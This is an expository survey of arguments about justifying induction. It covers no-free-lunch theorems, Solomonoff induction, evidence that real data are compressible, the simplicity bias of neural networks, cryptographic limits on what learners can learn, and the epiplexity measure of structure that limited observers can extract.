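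Wolpert replies that meta-induction, like any other method, has an expected error of one half on the next prediction, averaged over all possible futures. He sees Schurz's guarantee as one of the asymmetries described earlier. He doesn't count these as a reason to prefer a method, so he calls Schurz's reasoning "ultimately flawed". He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them, so the guarantees have little relevance to science.

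He is right that the guarantee doesn't make success likely. But under his own average over all futures, a meta-inductivist expects no more errors than anyone else, and she is also protected against doing much worse than the other methods on her list. For someone with no prior they can defend, that seems a good enough reason to adopt meta-induction. Someone who does have a prior may expect another method to do better, but then has to defend the prior.

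Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about priors. Schurz argues for treating all frequencies as equally likely, as did the statistician who could learn from the urn. Wolpert objects that statistical physics treats all *patterns* as equally likely, and that thousands of experiments support this. This argument is strange coming from him, since his own theorems imply that past experiments can't justify a prior for new cases without a further assumption. The experiments also concern how particles are arranged when physicists already know the laws and the total energy, so they don't show that we should treat all possible futures as equally likely.

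### Doubts about simplicity as a standard

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that Solomonoff induction solves many old philosophical problems about induction, but grants that other methods may do better on short sequences. Several critics doubt that Solomonoff induction supports a preference for simplicity at all.

Sterkenburg asks which feature of Solomonoff induction makes it reliable. The proof that it eventually predicts every computable sequence needs only that every program has some positive weight. The weights don't have to be 2⁻ⁿ for a program of *n* bits. Sterkenburg describes other ways to build the same family of predictors, in which the link between probability and program length is no longer clear, and concludes that it isn't obvious what Occam's razor contributes. The weights still have to shrink eventually as programs get longer, but someone can still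 give a favourite 1,000-bit program more weight than any 10-bit one.

Sterkenburg also argues that the ideal is out of reach, and that approximating it doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who approximates it has to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no program could make the decision, we can't claim that the method is within reach. This is awkward for an argument based on accessibility, because M^q is itself inaccessible. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as a formal optimum for unlimited computing power and hope that real systems can come close to it, but their theorem doesn't cover the approximations.

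Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, and defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist. But Neth argues that these approximations do not always converge. So two people who start with different computers, and use methods they can actually run, have no assurance that more data will bring them to agree.

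Learning theory offers a separate argument for simplicity, which Daniel Herrmann criticised in 2020. Sterkenburg accepts a qualified version of it for sets of hypotheses, but not for individual ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show why the distinction matters. Suppose one set contains only the rules "label everything 0" and "label everything 1", and another contains only an irregular labelling of the inputs and its exact opposite. Both sets have two members and a VC dimension of 1, so they have the same learning guarantees. More generally, the guarantees for any set of yes-or-no rules stay the same if every rule's labels are flipped at the same arbitrary selection of inputs. Learning theory therefore gives a reason to choose a small set of hypotheses, but no reason to fill it with simple ones.

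A more modest position is to stop looking for an ultimate justification. Sterkenburg calls this the established view among Bayesians, who hold that rationality constrains how people revise their beliefs but not the prior they start from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss philosophers who go further and reject Hume's assumption that induction needs a general principle about nature. On their view, an engineer who predicts when a bridge will need repair relies on facts about steel and traffic, and doesn't need to show that the universe is simple. This is a fair account of specialised work, but it helps less with a general agent, which has to find its own models.

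### Observers and regular worlds

The title of Simon McGregor's 2014 paper names anthropic bias as a remaining problem in Solomonoff induction. Anthropic bias arises because observers can only find themselves in conditions that allow observers to exist. An observer needs a stable body and a lasting memory, so anyone who wonders whether nature is regular must live where it has been regular for some time, but this does not show that nature will stay regular.

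This doesn't follow, because an observer's present existence depends only on the past. Suppose an observer can exist only if the first thousand bits of history follow a certain pattern, and consider the next ten bits. Only one of the 1,024 possible continuations keeps to the pattern. The observer exists now in all 1,024, so her existence is no evidence about which one is real. If they are all equally likely, the chance that the pattern continues is still 1 in 1,024. If she is still alive after those ten bits, she may again find that the regularities she needs have held, but she will be no better able to predict the next ten, just as the creatures that computed f₂ were no better able to predict what came next for having passed every test by the morning of day four.

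An observer also doesn't need much regularity to exist. Cosmologists discuss *Boltzmann brains*, observers that form by chance fluctuation with false memories of an orderly past and dissolve moments later. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that anyone who starts with a uniform prior over observations should expect the apparent order of the past to break down immediately, as it would for a Boltzmann brain, even if the universe contains no such brains.

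They then make the observer's situation easier by giving her a gigabyte of memory in a known state and letting her choose the laws of physics, as long as entropy never decreases. She starts with maximum uncertainty about everything else. She can make some measurements and store the results, but her beliefs about the universe never get more than a gigabyte away from complete disorder. She can't infer large-scale order in the rest of the universe from what she has measured. Ebtekar and colleagues report that an observer with a prior that favours short programs would make ordinary predictions even if she knew that the universe was full of Boltzmann brains.

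## Compressible data and the simplicity bias of neural networks

Past success can show where simple hypotheses have worked, though it can't prove that they will keep working. Goldblum and colleagues collected evidence of this kind from ordinary datasets and from *neural networks*, programs that pass an input through layers of simple units to produce an output. Training adjusts a network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. The researchers argue that real data and neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this is why a few network designs now handle tasks that used to need specialised programs.

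### Why nobody can learn random labels

They start with a no-free-lunch theorem about *classifiers*, predictors that give a probability to each possible label of an input. Suppose a dataset has *n* inputs, and someone has given each one a label picked uniformly at random from *C* classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* has an average log loss of at least

log₂ C − (K(*p*) + 2 log₂ K(*p*) + log₂(1/δ) + *c*)/*n*

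bits per label, where K(*p*) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a small constant that depends on the programming language. Treating all classes as equally likely loses log₂ C bits per label, so the second term limits how much any classifier can improve on guessing. The limit shrinks as the dataset grows. With two classes, a million inputs, a 10,000-bit classifier and δ = 0.001, it is about 0.01 if we ignore *c*. The classifier therefore loses at least 0.99 bits per label, while guessing loses 1.

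The proof works because a good classifier would give us a short way to write down the labels. We could make a file containing the classifier's program, 2 log₂ K(*p*) bits to mark where the program ends, and the coded labels, which take about as many bits as the classifier's total log loss. But hardly any random labelling fits in a file much shorter than *n* log₂ C bits, by the same counting argument as for coin flips. So for nearly all random labellings, either the program is long or the loss is high.

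Wolpert's theorem concerns unseen inputs, whereas this one concerns the labels in the dataset itself. A classifier of limited size can't even fit a large random dataset. A big enough classifier can fit one by storing the labels, and researchers have trained image networks to do this, although the stored labels don't help them classify new images. This theorem sets no useful limit on such a classifier, because K(*p*) is as large as the dataset.

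### Networks as compressors

If a trained network and the coded labels fit in a file much shorter than *n* log₂ C bits, the labels were almost certainly not uniformly random. The chance of saving 100 bits on random labels is below 1 in 10²⁹. This bound holds even if the network is chosen after seeing the labels, because the file has to include the network.

This makes the test hard to pass. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so listing their labels directly takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. A network with a million weights would take megabytes to store. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained networks with only 2,000 to 5,000 adjustable numbers, each of which moves all the weights together in a fixed random direction, and then rounded these numbers to save more space. The code for the network's design and the decoder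 took another 2.5 kilobytes.

The resulting files were still much shorter than the direct lists, both for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The same was true of most of the tables they tried, which they compressed using a simpler network with 250 to 2,000 adjustable numbers. They first discarded rows until every class in a table was equally common. Otherwise the test would have been too easy. If 95% of flights are on time, for example, a program can use that fact alone to store each label in an average of about 0.29 bits instead of 1. Where compression failed, the labels may still have had a pattern that a better compressor could find.

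They also compressed unlabeled data with the program bzip2. A set of Amazon reviews compressed to 393.2 megabytes, including the decompression program, and the LibriSpeech set of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes. The chance of compressing uniformly random data as much as the reviews is less than 10 to the power of minus one billion. After random shuffling, which preserves how often each symbol occurs but destroys the order, the files compressed to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. The original order therefore made the compressed reviews more than 50% smaller and the compressed speech about 14% smaller.

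These results rule out the uniform distribution for the datasets tested. Wolpert could accept this and still ask what structure the data have. Compressibility is a partial and very general answer. The next experiment tests whether it is specific enough to help a network designed for a different kind of data.

### Tables disguised as photographs

A *convolutional network*, a common design for images, checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns. This suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related and a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues gave such a network data from tables, including records of flight delays and of clicks on web pages. They turned each row into a grey image, with one pixel per feature and blank pixels to fill the gaps. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so the assumptions about pictures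 built into the network no longer hold.

The network still predicted well on new rows. To explain why, they used a bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new cases than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in error rate is at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)),

where K is the length of the compressed classifier in bits and *n* is the number of training examples. For a classifier of 8,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the difference is at most about 17 percentage points with 99% probability. With a million examples it is about 5 points. The formula doesn't depend on whether the data are pictures or tables. In the experiment, it accounted for most of the network's performance.

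This is good evidence that simple rules fit many kinds of real data. It is weaker evidence that networks are biased toward such rules, because the training method allowed only a small set of adjustable numbers and so forced the solutions to be compressible. A network that predicts well also may not predict as well as possible. Decision trees, an older method that splits the data with a series of yes-or-no questions, often do better than neural networks on data in tables.

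### What GPT-3 and an untrained GPT-2 find likely

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, which makes it easier to measure which sequences it favors. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on whole-number sequences generated by formulas. The formulas combine the number 2 and the position *i* using addition, multiplication and division that drops any remainder. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the size of the smallest formula that produces it, and compared sequences that were all 30 digits long.

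The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, much as Solomonoff's weights do. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than the much smaller versions did. But this bias could come entirely from GPT-3's training data, an enormous amount of human writing in which lists of even numbers and squares are presumably more common than the output of a seven-step formula.

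To separate the two explanations, they also tested untrained versions of the older GPT-2, with random weights. They generated a million strings of ten 0s and 1s, using new weights for each string. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that generates it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only 10 of the 1,024 possible strings have a complexity of 3 or less, but the untrained networks produced such strings far more often than coin flips would. The networks could also complete repetitive strings better than chance. By Wolpert's theorem, they do correspondingly worse on strings without a repeating pattern.

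A further test used 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source.

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

The gap between the random strings and the untrained networks is too large to be chance with this many samples, but it is only about 0.4%. Nearly all of the trained models' preference for repetition therefore came from training. However, the average may understate the untrained networks' bias. If one string in 270 were a single symbol repeated a hundred times and the rest were coin flips, the average would also be 98.00, yet the repeated-symbol strings would be vastly more common than under the uniform distribution.

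### Choosing among a hundred million models

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose a suitable method for each problem by cross-validation, even from an enormous list, although people often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that an expert has to choose. Suppose the program compares 100 million models on 20,000 examples held out from training and keeps the best. With so many candidates, one might do well on those examples by luck.

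The same bound shows that luck can't contribute much. Replacing K ln 2 with the natural logarithm of the number of models gives √((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / 40,000), or about 0.024. With 99% probability, the winner's error on new cases is therefore at most 2.4 percentage points above its error on the 20,000 examples. The paper gives 3.4 points, which is the result without the factor of 2 in the denominator, but the conclusion holds with either number.

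The argument extends to all models that someone could write in a few lines of code, since 280 characters are enough for a good vision model. The bound is looser here: if we count every string of 280 characters at 7 bits each, 20,000 examples limit the gap only to about 18 points, and getting it below 5 points takes about 270,000 examples. Nobody could search through every candidate anyway. As with the other guarantees from learning theory, even the best of these models may predict badly.

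Building one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity takes less work than choosing a network for each dataset by hand. One such learner combines GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, with ViT, a larger one that does well on large datasets, and penalises reliance on ViT. Its accuracy was close to that of the better network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was right 93.9% of the time, about the same as GoogLeNet alone, while ViT alone managed 72.0%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it reached 81.1%, about the same as ViT alone, while GoogLeNet alone reached 69.8%. On CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, compared with 75.2% for GoogLeNet alone.

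### Where the bias comes from

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the simplicity bias while keeping the task and the size of the network the same. In the type of network they used, a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions.

The networks had to learn a yes-or-no function of seven bits, and they trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors on them. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The network with the strong simplicity bias made far fewer errors on those inputs than the one with the weak bias when the true function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

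The weakly biased network still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If a network gives each one a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the growth in number and the fall in probability cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. A slightly weaker bias can therefore make a network produce mostly complex functions. Mingard and colleagues found that the strongly biased network was close to the point where the two effects cancel.

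Changing the starting weights might also have changed how training works. To check this, the researchers predicted the results without training by combining each network's initial bias with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions closely matched the trained networks. The researchers saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although those tasks are too large for the full calculation.

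Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that uniformly random weights can produce such a bias. They studied a deliberately crude method that repeatedly draws random weights until the network fits the training data. Their proof assumes that a much smaller network, the "teacher", could have produced all the labels. A large network can copy the teacher by matching its weights and disconnecting every spare unit. The weights leading into a disconnected unit can then have any value, so many settings of the large network's weights compute the same simple function.

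Suppose there are 10 inputs, the teacher has 3 units in its single middle layer, the large network has 100, and each weight can take 16 values. The large network has 1,100 weights, or 4,400 bits. To copy the teacher, it only needs the right values for 130 of them, or 520 bits. By the bound in the paper, about 7,500 examples are then enough for 95% accuracy with 99% probability. If all 4,400 bits mattered, the bound would require over 60,000. The proof explains how a huge network can learn from modest amounts of data, but only when a small network could have produced the labels.

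Not every network has this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks of many designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. The complexity depended on particular components, including the *activation function*, the rule each unit applies to its input. The popular *ReLU* rule, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, almost always produced simple functions, while sine-shaped activation functions could produce very complex ones. Connections that let a signal skip a layer also favored simple functions. When Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation, its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning.

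Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, tries to connect the bias of networks with skip connections to an exact measure of simplicity, the number of elementary logic operations in a circuit. The theory covers functions for which halving the error takes more than four times as many operations. For these functions, minimising a certain measure of the network's weights yields a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 operations are enough, the guarantee allows about a million. Jacot has not proved that ordinary training minimises this measure. Small circuits also differ from short programs, because a short program may run for a very long time, and the equivalent circuit can be enormous.

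### Tasks where the bias hurts

If components determine the bias, changing them should help on tasks where simplicity is the wrong preference. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by using a program to design the activation function. The program trained a network many times with a given function, measured the network's accuracy on unseen examples, and adjusted the function to improve it.

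For sorting images into classes, the designed functions were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled a smooth version of ReLU that many networks already use. ReLU networks did worse when they had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as a value near 7 for a picture of a seven, and the designed functions clearly helped on this version of the task.

The designed functions also closed the gap between networks and decision trees across 16 tables. In a table, a small change such as Saturday to Sunday can change the answer abruptly, and ReLU networks are slow to learn such jumps. The best level of complexity varied from table to table, and ReLU did quite well on some. This is consistent with the vision network's success on tables, because a bias can beat guessing on nearly all of them without being the best for each.

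The largest improvement was on arithmetic with numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and similar tasks. Over 22 of these tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, and networks with a single activation function designed for all 22 averaged 61.5%. These tasks are very simple in Kolmogorov's sense, since a program for adding on a clock takes one line. But Teney and colleagues measure complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls as its input changes gradually, and by that measure addition on a clock is complex, because the result keeps dropping from the highest value to 0. The results therefore show that standard networks are biased toward functions that change smoothly, which is a narrower bias than one toward short programs. They don't count against the idea that short programs generate real data.

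A simple rule can also fit the training data by relying on a feature that later stops predicting the label. In another test, each training image showed a digit next to a photograph, and either was enough to work out the label. A ReLU network learned to use only the digits. When the digit no longer matched the label, the network's accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing, although the photograph still matched. The designed functions could make the network rely more on the photographs, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

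*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting very simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. This is sensible advice about vision, but following it requires knowing that a problem is hard. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes between types of image task rather than treating simplicity bias as helpful for all of them.

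### Why the data and the networks match

Selection can explain part of the match, as it did for the population of creatures that had to pass a test each day. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at components like ReLU by trial and error, largely on vision tasks, so those components naturally suit images. This can explain why current networks have a bias that worked on earlier benchmarks, but not why the same bias also helps predict flight delays. Mingard and colleagues think the success of networks across many sciences must reflect something deep about the structure of nature, but they don't say what.

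People also selected the datasets. Someone who collects thousands of labelled examples usually expects the inputs to help predict the labels, and few people would publish a table matching lottery results to the weather. Published datasets therefore make the world look more predictable than a survey of all possible questions would. This selection matters less for a system that only has to answer questions people care about, but some of those, such as next year's share prices, may have no pattern that anyone can find.

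Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their findings will hold for all datasets and models. Expecting a new field to resemble the old ones is itself an induction, so it is open to the charge of circularity that Ebtekar and colleagues make. The experiments still give a reason to try a standard network on a new problem before designing a special one, since trying it takes little effort and testing it on fresh examples from the same source will show whether it worked.

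## Encrypted streams, natural images and the regularities a limited learner can use

Ordinary programs compressed the previous section's datasets in a reasonable time. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for computing time, so data can have a very short description that no practical learner will find.

A secure cipher produces such data. Ciphers scramble messages with a secret key, in this case 128 random bits. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a stream that looks like coin flips, which we can stop after a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that JAX, a machine-learning library, generates its random numbers this way.

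Suppose the cipher's program and the key together take 5,000 bits. By the regret bound for Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor loses at most about 5,000 bits over the whole gigabyte. A predictor that already knew the cipher would lose at most 128 bits, because it could start by giving equal weight to all 2¹²⁸ keys and drop each key that implied a wrong bit. After about 150 bits, almost certainly only the right key would remain.

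A practical learner receives the same 150 bits but can't carry out the elimination. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years. Unless somebody finds a much faster attack, a practical learner can't noticeably beat the rule "always predict one half", which loses 8 billion bits. A program with the right key built in would predict the stream perfectly, so this limit applies only to learners written before anyone chooses the key. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise count a method as inaccessible if it needs a specific random seed.

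No practical learner can predict the cipher stream, whereas a sequence built by reversing one predictor's guesses is only guaranteed to make that predictor fail. The program that generates the cipher stream doesn't contain a copy of any learner, and a laptop can run it in seconds.

### Pseudorandomness

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. A test is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it returns "yes" on the generator's output and on coin flips. As the seed gets longer, the advantage of every fast test must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of the seed's length.

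This is equivalent to saying that no fast program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. To see one direction, suppose a program predicted the next bit correctly 60% of the time. A test that answers "yes" when the prediction is right would then have an advantage of 0.1. Finzi and colleagues point out that a sorting program that makes random choices must also run almost as fast with pseudorandom bits as with real coin flips, because otherwise its running time could be used to tell them apart.

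Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Cryptographers know how to build them from *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but which no fast program can reverse for more than a negligible share of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. A proof that one-way functions exist would settle the open problem of whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, the cryptographic limits on learning therefore depend on an unproven assumption, though most computer scientists accept it.

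In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn a generator into a function that looks random. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. To find the function's value at a 40-bit input, we run the generator on a secret 128-bit seed. We keep the left half of the result if the input's first bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then run the generator on that half and use the second bit, and so on for 40 steps. The function has about a trillion inputs, but anyone with the seed can compute any value quickly.

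If the generator is secure, no fast learner can tell these values from random ones, even if it chooses which inputs to ask about. If we label each input with the last bit of its value, a learner that has seen the labels of a million inputs it chose will still be right only about half the time on a new input. For a learner with limited time, drawing a secret seed has nearly the same effect as drawing a function at random from all possible functions, which is the case in Wolpert's theorem where no learner does better than chance.

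Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this kind of result to simpler targets in 1989. They assumed that problems such as breaking the RSA cipher or factoring certain large numbers are hard. In a public-key cipher like RSA, anyone can encrypt, so an attacker can produce as many encrypted messages with known contents as she likes. A learner that could use these examples to learn to decrypt new messages would break the cipher. With the inputs in a suitable form, a logical formula of modest size can do the decryption, and so can a shallow circuit similar to a small neural network. So if the assumption holds, no fast learner can learn all such formulas or circuits from examples, or even do slightly better than guessing on all of them.

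This limits the result about "teacher" networks in the previous section, which relied on drawing random weights until the network fitted the data. If 520 bits of the weights have to be right, this search could take around 2⁵²⁰ draws. Kearns and Valiant's result implies that for some small teachers there is no practical shortcut.

Limited memory can also make a simple rule unlearnable. Suppose each example is a string of *n* random bits, labeled according to whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd or even. A learner that can store slightly more than *n* examples finds the positions by solving a set of equations. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner with much less than *n*² bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*. The proof does not rely on any cryptographic assumption.

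### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues want to measure how much structure a limited observer can extract from data. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss. The length of the winning program is the data's *epiplexity*, which stands for the structure the observer can use. The program's expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which stands for whatever still looks random.

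The string "01" repeated a million times has low entropy and low epiplexity, since a tiny program predicts it. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than the short one that gives each outcome a probability of one half. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom strings score almost the same as coin flips for an observer limited to fast programs. For *n* bits of output, if no fast test can tell them from coin flips with an advantage above ε, the entropy is more than *n* − 2 − *n*ε bits and the epiplexity is at most *n*ε plus a constant. With a gigabyte of output and ε equal to one in a billion, *n*ε is 8, so the entropy is within about 10 bits of the 8 billion that coin flips would have.

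Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A heuristic estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If a network's loss falls steadily from 5 bits per symbol to 1 over a million symbols, that area is 2 million bits. On cipher output the loss never falls, and on a repeated "01" it falls almost at once, so both estimates are close to zero. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long, usually gives a smaller estimate, and ranks datasets similarly.

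They tested the idea on *elementary cellular automata*, rows of 0s and 1s in which each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the original row has moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1, but not both. The networks made no progress on this rule. Under rule 54, they kept improving during training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules fit in eight bits, so program length doesn't predict which ones a network can learn.

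In another experiment with rule 30, the networks had to predict only four steps ahead, but up to five of the 32 starting cells were hidden. They succeeded, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every combination of hidden values. Such a search is practical for five cells, which have 32 possible combinations, but not for a 128-bit key.

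Epiplexity also depends on the observer's compute budget. In another test with rule 54, a network that directly predicted the row 64 steps ahead kept extracting more structure as its budget grew. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. Finzi and colleagues think this second network had probably learned the rule, while the first relied on recurring shapes that move and collide. They suggest that natural data could also have a much simpler description if we could simulate the underlying physics, but no physical observer could do that much computation.

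Among the natural data they tested, text had the highest epiplexity and small greyscale images the lowest, with chess games in between. Over 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks, mostly because nobody can predict the exact brightness of each pixel. By this measure, images look closer to the cipher stream than text does. But telling whether an image shows a cat doesn't require the exact pixels, and the remaining 1% may be enough. Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether it helps with a particular task.

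### Why so few parameters are enough

A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey is one of 256^1,000,000 possible images. A table giving the probability that each image shows a cat would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe, yet neural networks with only millions of parameters classify such pictures well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that this is possible because the laws of physics produce only a tiny, special fraction of all imaginable data.

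The argument starts with the probability of the data given its cause, such as the probability of an image given that it shows a cat. The logarithm of this probability can be written as a polynomial whose terms are products of measurements in the data. A general polynomial has too many terms to work with, but in physics much simpler ones usually suffice.

Suppose a microphone takes 1,000 readings of air pressure. If the polynomial is *low-order*, with at most two readings multiplied together in any term, it has 1,001 × 1,002 / 2 = 501,501 coefficients. *Locality* means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, so we can drop every product of two readings that aren't next to each other in time. This leaves a constant, 1,000 single readings, 1,000 squares and 999 products of neighbours, or 3,000 coefficients. (The paper gives 2,000, which seems to leave out the single readings.)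 *Symmetry* means that the same law holds at every moment, so all the single readings share one coefficient, as do all the squares and all the products of neighbours. The constant is fixed because the probabilities must add up to 1, so only three free coefficients remain.

Lin and colleagues point out that the equations for electromagnetism, fluids and magnets all correspond to polynomials of degree 2 to 4. The standard model of particle physics has degree 4 and only 32 parameters. But these properties don't always carry over to the data. Even a very simple system can produce a complicated distribution if we discard some of the variables or measure complicated functions of them. A camera that scrambled its pixels in a fixed order would keep all the information in a scene but destroy locality.

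Their last property is *layered* structure. Data often come from a chain of steps, each depending only on the one before. For example, about ten numbers describing the universe as a whole determine some 10⁴ numbers about how matter clumped. These determine about 10⁸ numbers describing the oldest light, and after two more steps a satellite records 10¹² measurements. Each step takes only a modest number of parameters to describe. Lin and colleagues prove that an observer can work back from the measurements to the original causes one step at a time, without losing any information that chance hadn't already destroyed. A network with many layers can work back in the same way.

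They also prove that removing layers can greatly increase the number of units a network needs, using multiplication as an example. Four units are enough to multiply two numbers, because a smooth activation function can approximate squaring, and (*u* + *v*)² − (*u* − *v*)² = 4*uv*. To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the 16 results in pairs, and so on. This takes 31 multiplications, or 124 units. A network with a single hidden layer needs 2³² units, or about 4.3 billion, to multiply the same numbers to any desired accuracy.

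This result covers only networks with one hidden layer and numbers that vary continuously. If every number is 0 or 1, a single unit can multiply all 32, since the product is 1 only when the sum is 32. The theorem shows that some functions need depth, but not how often they come up in practice.

### Simple steps that are hard to undo

Rule 30 has the properties that Lin and colleagues rely on. Each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbors in the previous row, the rule is the same everywhere, and the final row comes from a chain of identical steps. Yet the networks learned nothing about the row 48 steps ahead. Ciphers also work by repeating simple steps. The proof that an observer can undo such a chain one step at a time sets no limit on how long each step takes to compute, so the physical argument can't be the whole explanation.

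In a related argument, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that deep networks succeed by exploiting *compositional sparsity*, and that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently has this property. A function is compositionally sparse if it is built up from simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, a full table for a function of eight inputs with ten possible values each has 100 million entries. If the function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, seven tables of 100 entries are enough, provided that the intermediate results also have ten possible values. The argument has a similar gap, because encryption with a fixed key can also be computed efficiently and so, by their claim, is compositionally sparse. Compositional sparsity can therefore explain why a reasonably small network for a task exists, but not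 why training finds it.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this point about Lin and colleagues, arguing that the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work. It looks for the answer in correlations in the data, including those that let a network recognise an object from its pixels despite changes in position or appearance.

A learner seems able to improve by small steps on photographs but not on ciphers. A guess about where a cat's ear is can be wrong by one pixel and still be useful. With a good cipher, a key that is right in 127 of its 128 bits gives predictions no better than a completely wrong key, so the learner can't tell that it is close.

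Averaging also preserves useful information about many physical systems. Lin and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a liquid will burn someone's finger. A full description of the liquid would cover about 10²³ particles, but its temperature is almost all she needs to know. They also show that, in a simple model of images, replacing each block of 10 by 10 pixels with its average shrinks one coefficient by a factor of 100, the next by 10,000, and so on, leaving only a few that matter. By contrast, averaging a cipher stream gives a number very close to one half, whatever the key.

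In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described a similar property, which he called *near-decomposability*. A system has it if the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them, each room soon reaches an even temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. We can study one room almost on its own over an hour, and over a day we need only the average temperature of the others. Simon thought that many natural and social systems are like this, but warned that we may fail to notice or understand the ones that aren't.

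### Systems too complex to model

Much of what an intelligent agent has to deal with, such as weather, markets and conversation, looks harder to model than a photograph. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that such complexity makes AGI impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning and replies to it. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain, they argue, is a complex system whose behaviour depends on more than its last few states, and averaging over time or over many cases loses essential information. They conclude that no adequate model is possible, and that even an approximate one will diverge from reality exponentially fast.

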